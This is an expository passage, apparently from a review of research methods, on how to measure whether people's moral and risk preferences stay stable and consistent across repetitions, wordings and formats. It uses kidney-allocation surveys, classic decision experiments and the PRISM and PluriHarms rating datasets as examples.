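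Familiarity has less support as an explanation. People noticed more swaps when the subject was their own moral views, but experience with homes or films did not make people more accurate about their weights, and experience with language models did not detectably bring PRISM participants' priorities closer to their ratings. Experience may still matter for choices much less familiar than renting a home. Deciding who should get a kidney is new to most respondents, even though each feature is easy to understand. None of these studies tested whether people can report their weights for such a decision.

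To ask fewer questions in the kidney survey, a researcher could begin with about a dozen varied pairs, so that respondents see the features and their ranges. She could then ask respondents to divide 100 points among the features and to say, for each one, which direction they prefer and whether it matters only above a certain level. Most of the remaining questions should be pairs for which the reported weights and the weights fitted to the first choices predict different answers. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study, the predictions differed for about 16% of the choices.

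Suppose a respondent gives body weight no points, but her choices consistently favour patients of normal weight. The researcher can test whether the pattern continues in new pairs of patients with the same medical prospects. If it does, a model fitted to her choices will predict her next choice better than her report does, though her report may be the better guide to how she thinks a hospital should decide. The researcher can tell her about the pattern and ask whether she wants body weight to count. She may decide that it shouldn't, or explain that she was worried about complications.

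## Repeating questions to measure stability over time

A respondent's choices may favour patients of normal weight one day and show no such pattern the next. Surveys that collect moral judgements for AI systems almost always question each person only once, according to Boerstler and colleagues, so researchers cannot know how often this happens. To find out, they have to ask the same people some of the same questions again.

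### Choosing and hiding the repeated questions

In Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study, each session had 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, 46 were random, and two were attention checks in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant. The researchers asked participants to complete a session every weekday for two weeks, so anyone who completed all ten saw each repeated pair 20 times.

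The random pairs help hide the repeated ones. The researchers also swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of the features. This matters because someone who recognises a question may give the answer she remembers, which makes her judgement look more stable than it is. Swapping sides also identifies people who always pick the left-hand patient.

Half of the repeated pairs should be easy ones that nearly everyone answers the same way, because they show how much of the instability comes from carelessness. Suppose a respondent departs from her usual answer on 1% of the easy pairs. When she clicks without reading, she still gives her usual answer half the time by luck, so she is probably clicking at random about 2% of the time. If she is equally careless on the hard pairs, carelessness explains only about one percentage point of her instability there. But she may skim more when a pair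 takes effort. Easy pairs also don't reveal a lazy rule, such as looking only at life expectancy, if the rule favours the patient nearly everyone would choose.

The other half should divide people, and testing them beforehand helps confirm that they do. In Boerstler and colleagues' first study, only one of the three pairs designed to be controversial was. Keswani and colleagues tried 17 candidate pairs on 67 people and kept six that covered a wide range of agreement.

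Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, explain the trade-off in choosing how long to wait before repeating a question. A longer gap gives respondents more time to forget the question, but also more time for something relevant to change. More participants also drop out, and those who stay may be unusually consistent. Jenke and King therefore usually repeat a question within a single survey, after several similar ones. Most of their questions ask people to choose between two political candidates described in a table, much like the choices between kidney patients. They adapted the design from Clayton and colleagues, none of whose 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice. Some may have noticed and said nothing, as some of Wu's participants did when he swapped their answers, but Jenke and King's other tests of memory also suggested that respondents don't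 remember the earlier question.

A respondent is unlikely to change her mind within a few minutes, so differences between her answers to the same question within a session mostly show how much they vary when her preferences haven't changed. Differences between days can also reflect real changes in her preferences. Keswani and colleagues, and Boerstler and colleagues in their second study, showed each pair twice per session, which lets a researcher compare the variation within a session with the variation between days.

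### Reading a stability score

Response stability is the number of times a person gave her more frequent answer, divided by the number of times she saw the question. Someone who chose Patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. With two options, the lowest possible score is 50%. Keswani and colleagues use the same formula, although one sentence in their paper describes stability as the share of answers that *depart* from the usual one.

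A person's rate of departures is lower than the rate at which two of her answers disagree. Suppose she departs from her usual answer 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Her answers on two days disagree if she gives the usual answer on the first day and the other one on the second, or the reverse. Each has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, so the total is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

If each answer to a two-option question independently departs from the person's usual answer with probability q, two answers will differ with probability 2q(1 − q). A departure rate of 10% therefore gives a disagreement rate of 18%, so reports that "10% of answers changed" and "18% of answers changed" may describe the same behaviour.

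Guessing produces a score well above 50%, because whichever answer happens to come up more often counts as the usual one. Ten coin tosses come out five and five only about a quarter of the time, and any other split raises the score. The average depends on the number of repeats:

| Times the person sees the pair | Average stability from guessing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 6 | 66% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 59% |

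A stability of 75% is therefore no better than guessing if people saw each pair twice, but well above guessing if they saw it 20 times. Even ten repeats give little information about one person. Someone who chooses Patient A 60% of the time in the long run will score about 65% on average, barely above the guessing baseline. About one in nine people who guess will score 80% or more.

### Non-attitudes or bad questions?

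Political scientists have argued about unstable answers since 1964, when Philip Converse analysed a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and gave answers that researchers call non-attitudes. In Zaller and Feldman's (1992) summary of his view, these respondents chose between the options almost at random.

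Part of Converse's evidence was that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the last one as well as their answers in the middle interview did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the middle interview should have been the better predictor. Converse proposed that some people held firm opinions and never changed them, while the rest answered at random. This explanation fitted the answers almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, and less well for the other questions.

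The main objection is that a vague question can make real opinions look random. Someone might firmly believe that the government should supply electricity but leave housing to private builders. Her answer to a question about both could depend on which comes to mind first. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) used a statistical model that allows for such vagueness and attributed nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data to the questions. Achen also found only slight differences in how well people understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp division between people who have opinions and people who guess.

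Converse had partly anticipated this objection. He found that people who had brought up an issue on their own earlier in the interview answered the standard question about it much more consistently. The question therefore worked well enough for people who cared. This shows that interest matters, but it doesn't rule out vagueness, because people who have thought about an issue may also interpret a vague question the same way each time.

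Asking everyone the same question twice can't show whether everyone is slightly inconsistent or some people are guessing. In 53 of Jenke and King's surveys, an average of 23% of respondents gave different answers to the same question. This could happen if everyone had a preference but departed from it about 13% of the time, since 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 is about 23%. It could also happen if 54% never changed their answer and the other 46% guessed, since guessers would give different answers half the time. Asking ten times would help distinguish these cases, because only about 24% of respondents would give the same answer every time in the first case, compared with 54% in the second.

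Jenke and King conclude that people's choices are partly random by nature, and they don't blame instability on missing preferences or bad questions. They compared four questions from a major election survey with improved versions and detected no difference in instability. Taking more time did help. People who spent about two seconds on a question were no more consistent than coin tosses, but instability levelled off at 22% beyond about ten seconds.

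To test this, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better one and asked them to vote for four offices. Anyone trying to make the best choice should have picked A every time, but 45% did not. Across eight versions of the experiment, about half did not on average. These people may not have been choosing at random, since someone who gives B one vote out of four may be hedging on purpose. Either way, the result offers another explanation for unstable answers. A person who is 75% sure that A is better may choose A 75% of the time, and two of her answers will then disagree 37.5% of the time. She has a preference but is uncertain which option serves it.

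### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues asked people about the same patients far more often than the election surveys asked about policies. They recruited 30 people for their first study and 82 for their second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the requested answers. Stability was about 99% on the easy pairs in both studies. It was 90% on the one truly controversial pair in the first study and 86–88% on the three controversial pairs in the second. The share of changed answers is given as 10–18% in the abstract, but it is about 10–14% in the results for these pairs.

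The first section's table shows one of the controversial pairs. Participants chose Patient A, who would gain 25 years, 63% of the time. Average stability was 86%, meaning that people departed from their own usual answer 14% of the time on average. Allowing for the wide differences between people, two randomly chosen answers from the same person would disagree about 20% of the time. That is close to Jenke and King's 23%, although their respondents answered twice within minutes. The days between answers may therefore have added little instability, but this comparison is only suggestive because the people and the questions were different.

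The spread of scores shows whether a few people were guessing or many were wavering:

| Stability | Pair from the first section | Second controversial pair | Third controversial pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 4 people | 4 | 3 |
| 60–69% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 70–79% | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 90–99% | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| 100% | 20 | 15 | 23 |

(Each column adds up to 55, although the main analysis covers 52 people, so the proportions are more reliable than the exact counts.)

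Some people apparently had a firm preference about the pair of patients from the first section, many leaned one way, and a few may have had no preference at all. Of the 55 participants, only 20 never changed their answer, and only 9 (16%) scored below 70%. Converse's two groups fit these results poorly. They would require about a third of participants to be guessing and the rest never to change their answer. Someone who guesses 20 times scores below 70% almost nine times in ten, so about 30% of participants should have scored that low. The assumption that everyone wavers equally fits even worse, since hardly anyone would then have given the same answer 20 times.

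On the second controversial pair, 53% of choices went to one patient and 47% to the other, but people stuck to their usual choice 86% of the time, so most of the disagreement was between people.

Neither slips of the hand nor haste explains the changed answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in less than 2% of cases. On the three controversial pairs, participants took an average of 11 to 14 seconds to give answers that departed from their usual choice, compared with 9 to 10 seconds for the others.

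Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's fitted attribute weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. Choices were more stable when the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial pairs. This result is partly circular, because they estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones. If someone alternates between two patients, the fitted weights will place those patients close together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from the other pairs, and they also found that choices between closer pairs were less stable.

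Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. In the second study, models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people on 73%. The researchers found this small difference surprising, but the comparison was uneven because each same-person model used data from one session, while the models of different people used all their sessions and so contained less error.

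To estimate how much of the disagreement comes from fitting the models, the researchers had a program apply one fixed rule to the same pairs. Models fitted to its different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. Small samples, rather than changes in how people decide, could therefore explain more than half of the shortfall from 100% for real people. The exact share is uncertain because real people may use rules that are harder to learn.

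### Signs of change over two weeks

Data from two occasions cannot separate a change of mind from random variation, as Zaller and Feldman note. With three or more, a researcher can check whether answers further apart in time disagree more often. Here are two invented groups that look the same after two sessions:

| | Sessions 1 and 2 disagree | Sessions 2 and 3 disagree | Sessions 1 and 3 disagree |
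|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone departs from a fixed preference 10% of the time | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 18% change their minds after session 1, and a different 18% after session 2 | 18% | 18% | 36% |

Keswani and colleagues had enough people and sessions to look for this pattern. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were most consistent when most features favoured the same patient. Even the lowest rate, 6%, is far above the 1% or less that Boerstler and colleagues found for easy pairs. One reason may be that Boerstler and colleagues accepted only people with a long record of approved work on such surveys.

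Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in how people decided by fitting a model to each session and correcting the agreement between models for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the corrected score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The score fell as the time between sessions grew. The trend was weak, with a correlation of −0.12, but random variation around a fixed preference would not produce any trend.

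They then divided people at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the agreement between their session models. This gave 153 people who were unstable on both and 147 who were stable on both. Models trained on one person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. A language model trained on everyone's answers did 5 points worse for that group. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because no model can predict every answer of someone who sometimes answers the same question differently. But in three of four tests, errors in the unstable group also tended to increase with the number of questions since training, which suggests that some of these people were changing how they decided.

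For people with stable answers, the models relied on fewer features over time. These people may have got tired and stopped reading everything, or they may have learned through practice which features they cared about. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations and conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which is right for a given person.

### Agreeing with an answer from two years ago

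Two weeks is a short time to test a preference that may guide a system for years. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) has the longest gap, at two years, and brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset to test personalised models. In 2023, each participant had written a short statement, a few sentences long, about how an AI system should behave. The researchers showed participants their own statements and asked whether they still reflected their preferences, and 92% agreed. The proportion who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% over those two years, so increased experience did not lead many people to reject their earlier views.

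Participants could also edit the text, and 47% did. The edits averaged 121 single-character changes, about the length of a sentence. Kirk and colleagues describe this as small, but the originals were only two to five sentences long. Someone can agree that a statement still describes her and then add what now matters most to her. Of the specific preferences the researchers looked for in the texts, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

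Agreeing with an old answer when shown it is weaker evidence of a stable preference than giving the same answer again without a reminder. Most people would accept a statement such as "be honest and admit mistakes" even if it had never been a priority for them. A person may also want to appear consistent, especially if she knows the words are hers. Wu's participants often defended responses they had rejected when the page presented those responses as their own choices. The page also doesn't prompt her to think of a concern she has dropped from her priorities or never wrote down.

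A researcher could get stronger evidence from the same people by asking for a fresh description before showing them the old one. The researcher could also show some participants a stranger's statement. If 85% of them said it reflected their preferences, 92% agreement with one's own statement would be weak evidence of stability, but it would be much stronger evidence if only 40% did. Agreement may be enough for a developer who only wants permission to keep using the old statement, but it does not show that the person would have come up with the same priorities again.

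### Telling a change of mind from noise

A stability score ignores the order of the answers. Suppose one respondent chooses Patient A in the first five sessions and Patient B in the last five, while another switches back and forth but also chooses each five times. Both have a stability of 50%, but only the first looks like someone who has changed her mind. If five As and five Bs came in random order, there would be a single switch less than 1% of the time. With hundreds of respondents and several pairs each, a few such sequences will still occur by chance, so the researcher needs further evidence before concluding that a particular respondent changed her mind.

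Her choices on other pairs can provide it. If she has decided that working hours should not count, she should stop favouring patients who will work more. The random pairs in each session make this easy to check. A change that affects only one pair is more likely to be noise or a close call.

The researcher can also ask her whether one of her choices was a mistake or something changed. Ideally, the researcher shows her the two patients again with both of her past choices, without saying which was more recent. As with any reported reason, her explanation is useful only if it predicts new choices.

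If the variation is noise, the learner should combine the answers. Suppose each answer someone gives has a 14% chance of departing from her usual choice. The majority of three answers will be wrong only about 5% of the time, and the majority of five about 2%. Averaging is a mistake when she has changed her mind, because five As followed by five Bs then look like indifference. Giving more weight to recent answers solves that problem, but if nothing has changed, it discounts older answers that are just as good.

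When the change is real, Keswani and colleagues think that which answer to follow depends on why she changed. If she learned a new fact, the later answer is the better guide. If she was tired by the last session and looked only at dependents, the earlier answers are better, even though they are out of date. The effect of practice is harder to judge. She may have worked out what she thinks by making the choices, in which case her later answers express a preference she did not have at the start. A researcher should follow them if the aim is to learn her considered view rather than her first reactions. If nobody can find out why she changed, it is safest to keep both answers, with their dates, and ask again before a system acts on either.

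Boerstler and colleagues point out that the pairs on which people waver are the most informative about how someone trades one feature off against another. On an easy pair, almost any set of weights predicts the same choice. The learner should therefore keep the unstable answers and use them to estimate how strongly the person leans. A respondent who is indifferent between two patients can reasonably choose either, but the choice still matters to the patients. Her choice on one occasion doesn't provide a rule that both patients could accept, so a hospital that used her answers would still need one for such cases.

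## Testing whether answers agree across wordings and formats

A respondent can give the same answer in every session and still contradict herself when the researcher changes the question's wording or format. Consistency tests check for such contradictions by comparing answers that should agree if she has the kind of preference the researcher assumes. A failed test shows that some assumption is wrong, though not necessarily the assumption that she has a preference.

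| Test | What it assumes | In the kidney survey |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | One scale fits all the options | Someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C |
| Equivalent wording | The preference is about the outcome, not its description | "90% survive" and "10% die" lead to the same choice |
| Choice and pricing | The same values produce every kind of answer | The patient she chooses also gets the higher rating |
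| Order | Neither position nor earlier questions matter | A pair gets the same answer at the start and at the end |
| Size | More of a good thing is worth more | She would pay more for 1,000 extra kidneys than for 10 |

### Cycles and mistakes

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce cyclic preferences. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others offered 25 cents less and one more chance in 24, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. People can easily overlook the difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles is obvious, so they may prefer the last, which completes a cycle. Eight students chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times, and Tversky concluded that people can be consistently and predictably intransitive.

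A few cycles would not show this, because a person with transitive preferences produces some by mistake. Suppose she ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time, independently for each pair. Her answers form a cycle if her only mistake is on A and C, or if she gets that pair right and both of the others wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

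Someone with a consistent ranking who independently makes an error on 10% of pairwise choices will produce a cycle in 9% of triples. With an error rate of q, the share is q(1 − q), which rises to 25% for someone who chooses at random. Five options contain ten triples, so a person with a 10% error rate would average 0.9 cycles each time they compared all the pairs.

How often cycles appear also depends on which pairs she gets wrong. A and C are further apart on her scale than either is from B, so she may never confuse them. A cycle then requires mistakes on both of the other pairs, which happens only 1% of the time. A researcher who finds cycles in 9% of triples needs to estimate the error rate for each pair, which can be done by repeating questions, before deciding whether the cycles reflect more than random mistakes.

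People may also change their ranking between answers. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many meetings, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so her majority choices form a cycle even though her ranking is transitive every day.

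If every answer comes from some transitive ranking, the choice probabilities have to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, scores 1.1 and fails, even though her majority choices contain no cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 data sets from groups of people. Only 12 broke the rule, and four of those violations were statistically significant, compared with about five expected by chance. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne, in which only one of Tversky's violations remained significant.

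In a 2020 reanalysis of another experiment, Birnbaum warns that this test can give false conclusions when people have different preferences or make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. His alternative uses repeated questions to estimate error rates. For *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), he asked each person to make each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. The dispute continues, and some economists have used response times to argue that two existing data sets contain real cycles, whatever form the errors take. Cycles are still weak evidence that a respondent has no ranking of patients, since careful people produce some too.

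### The same outcome in different words

Tests of wording usually show each version to a different group, because a person who sees both may notice that they are equivalent. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

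| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| People saved | 72% | 28% |
| People who die | 22% | 78% |

Random mistakes cannot explain this difference, because if both groups had the same preferences and made mistakes equally often, about the same percentage of each would have chosen the certain outcome. Comparing randomly chosen groups therefore doesn't require an estimate of the error rate, as long as the groups are large enough. But it can't identify which people would have changed their answers.

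Critics have questioned whether the two versions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200. Later experiments that spelled out what would happen to everyone found smaller effects. The researcher has to judge whether two wordings describe the same outcome, and a respondent who disagrees can fail the test without being inconsistent.

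Neither wording is a neutral standard for correcting the other. A system that learned from the first group's answers would avoid risks with people's lives, while one that learned from the second group's would accept such risks. A developer who uses only one wording won't see this conflict, however many people answer.

### Choosing and pricing

Changing the form of the answer can reverse a preference even when the description stays the same. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of several pairs of imaginary bets with roughly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest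 price they would accept for each bet if they owned it.

Someone who would rather play the safe bet should not accept a lower price for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked for more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite contradiction was rare, and 144 students never made it. The combined results from six pairs were:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
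|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether mistakes could explain these results. They assumed that people had one true preference in each pair and made errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. They found that no combination of values fitted the results.

Random mistakes alone cannot explain the reversals. Students gave the long shot the higher price 88% of the time. Random mistakes pull such a figure towards 50%, so if they were the only cause, at least 88% of the students' true preferences would favour the long shot. But students chose it only 49% of the time, so they would have to be choosing practically at random, and their choices would be unrelated to their prices. In fact, they chose the safe bet 73% of the time when they had priced it higher and 48% of the time when they had not.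 They also did not regard the choices as close. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, and their ratings were as high for pairs with reversals as for the others.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people approach the two tasks differently. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the odds, but usually not by enough. Students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average winnings and the safe bets 7 cents below. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

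In a further experiment, 14 students received careful instructions and played for real money. Six priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. Such a contradiction can be stable. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, one student chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. Repeating either question alone would not have exposed the conflict.

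If he acted on his final answers, he would pay 550 points for the long shot, exchange it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points. The researchers interviewed the 11 students whose preferences had reversed and explained the inconsistency to them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after seeing how they could lose points in this way, and two refused because they felt their answers were right.

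Gambling experience does not seem to prevent reversals. When Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work in Las Vegas, casino customers also chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A system that learned from people's choices would therefore tend to prefer safer options than one that learned from their prices. Earlier work by the same researchers found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mostly on the odds, as choices do, so ratings may not behave like prices.

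### Order and size

An earlier question can change an answer by bringing a relevant principle to mind. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% agreed, but 73% agreed when it followed a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters.

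The other question probably reminded people that the rule should apply to both sides. Random mistakes cannot explain the difference, and the higher figure may be the better guide to what people would think after reflection. Randomising the question order would reveal the effect but not remove it, and the average, about 55%, would describe neither group.

Scope tests check whether people's answers change with the amount at stake. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. These answers imply a value of 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

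A common explanation is that people imagine one bird soaked in oil and name a sum that reflects how they feel about it. But the test assumes that they care about the number of birds. The survey also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. To someone who mainly wants the species to survive, all three losses may seem small. Someone who cares about each bird should pay noticeably more to save a hundred times as many, but not necessarily a hundred times as much, since her income is limited.

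### How people construct preferences

In 1995 Paul Slovic offered an account of preferences that could explain many of these results. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people build a preference when they need one, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking of outcomes they already have. The question affects both what comes to mind and how much each consideration counts. A request for a price draws attention to money, while people asked to choose often rely on the feature that seems most important, because that makes the decision easy to justify.

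Slovic had demonstrated this in 1988 with Tversky and Shmuel Sattath. They described two road safety programmes, one with 500 expected deaths a year and costing $55 million, the other with 570 deaths and costing $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% gave an amount that implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

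Suppose someone in the second group said that the safer programme would be as good as the cheaper one if it cost $40 million. She should then prefer the cheaper programme, since the safer one actually costs $55 million. The safer programme leads to 70 fewer deaths, so her answer implies a value of ($40 million − $12 million) / 70, or $400,000, per life. Choosing the safer programme at $55 million implies a value of at least $614,000. A learner that needs a price for a life would get different values from the two questions, and the answers alone would not show which is right.

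Constructed answers can still contain information. Both groups presumably wanted fewer deaths and lower costs, and hardly anyone would reject a programme that was better on both. The form of the question mainly affects how people trade deaths against costs. Someone who has considered that trade-off many times may have settled on a view, so the account does not imply that people construct every preference when asked.

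Slovic's account also differs from the idea that people make random mistakes about a fixed preference. Asking the same question many times reduces the effect of random mistakes on the average answer, but not the effect of the question's wording. To measure that effect, a researcher has to vary the wording.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary number

A set of answers can pass several tests and still depend on something irrelevant. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price in dollars and said whether she would buy each product at that price. She then stated the most she would pay, knowing she might really have to buy something.

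Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard and $26 for the trackball, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16 and $9. Yet more than 95% of all students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. An irrelevant number influenced how much students offered, but they still ranked the products sensibly, a pattern Ariely and colleagues called coherent arbitrariness.

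They found the same pattern when they asked students how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant sound. Students wanted more for longer sounds, so their answers would pass a test of sensitivity to size. But those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents wanted about 40. People can therefore respond sensibly to differences they see without a firm idea of the right starting point.

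Coherence does not establish validity. A student who offers $56 and $26 for two products is as coherent as one who offers $16 and $9. Tests of transitivity or size compare a student's answers only with one another, so they cannot detect an influence that shifted all of them together. Repeating a question might not help either, because she may remember her earlier price. To detect such an influence, a researcher has to vary the irrelevant number at random across people, as Ariely and colleagues in effect did.

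Later attempts to repeat the work found weaker effects, so the size of the influence is uncertain, but it is still worth checking for in questions about hypothetical outcomes. In a standard gamble, for example, a researcher could start half the respondents at a 90% chance of full health and half at 50%. If the two groups end up with different values for the same illness, a learner should not treat either number as a measurement of that value. It may still be able to use the order in which people rank several illnesses.

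### Inconsistent ratings in AI datasets

The same problems can occur when people rate AI systems' replies. Ghafouri and colleagues divide such ratings into four kinds and propose a different treatment for each.

| Kind of response | What it reflects | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to give an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
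| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly not yet settled | Use it for training and allow for differences between people |

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM conversations for repeated ratings and found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

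One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team called this a non-attitude because they could not think of any preference that would explain it. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A reply that only repeated the user's message got scores of 47 and 1 from a single person, which the team put down to confusion.

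These 44 cases cannot show how common each kind of response is, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. Their wider estimate is that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of the 136 involved the same prompt and reply. Most of the others involved different replies to the same prompt, which someone with consistent preferences may score differently.

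The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They considered the type of content when classifying each case, so it isn't surprising that they called all 18 cases about greetings and other generic content non-attitudes. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. Comparison between replies could also explain some cases, because PRISM participants often scored several replies to the same message together. A plain greeting might get a high score beside a poor reply and a low one beside three warmer greetings.

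Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. The same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%.

| Subject of the two requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
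|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safeguards | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The average ratings for those requests differ by about 15 points, which suggests that one wording sounded more alarming to many people. The two app requests have almost the same average, so people who changed their ratings must have moved in both directions. They may have read the requests differently, or their ratings may vary a lot regardless of wording. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so the data can't show how often ratings would differ by 30 points without any change in wording.

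The requests may not be equivalent either. The team found candidate pairs with a program that scores the similarity of two texts, and one researcher judged which pairs made the same request. One of the app requests says the weaknesses should not be exploited, while the other asks for detailed steps, so an annotator could reasonably consider the second more dangerous. The team also used four pairs in which they expected one request to seem more harmful, and 7.9% of comparisons clearly went the other way. Annotators could reasonably disagree with those expectations too, although some ratings are hard to defend. One person rated a request for a graphic story about cruelty to a cat at 6 and a milder version at 100.

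### Who counts as inconsistent?

The most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. To identify these annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings

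A score near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most people scored below 1, and the scores did not divide annotators into reliable and unreliable groups. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. People with below-median scores, whose ratings were more consistent, rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. The team concludes that inconsistent ratings tend to be more permissive and that the inconsistency does not average out.

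But this score does not measure whether people give the same answer twice. Some requests about self-harm come from people who want to avoid it, so a careful annotator might rate five such requests 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a variance of 800. If her ratings of random requests vary by the same amount, her score is 1, although she may have good reasons for every distinction. Another annotator rates the same five requests between 96 and 100, a variance of 2. If she rates harmless requests near 0, her ratings within random groups of requests will vary widely, and her score will be close to zero. This makes her appear far more consistent, though she may only be drawing fewer distinctions.

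This could also explain why people with low scores give higher ratings. If someone rates nearly every harmful request close to 100, her ratings have little room to vary within a theme, and her average will also be high. Dividing by the variance of her own ratings corrects for this if she rates everything near the top, but not if she also gives low ratings to harmless requests in other themes. Repeating identical requests would show whether strict annotators are more reliable.

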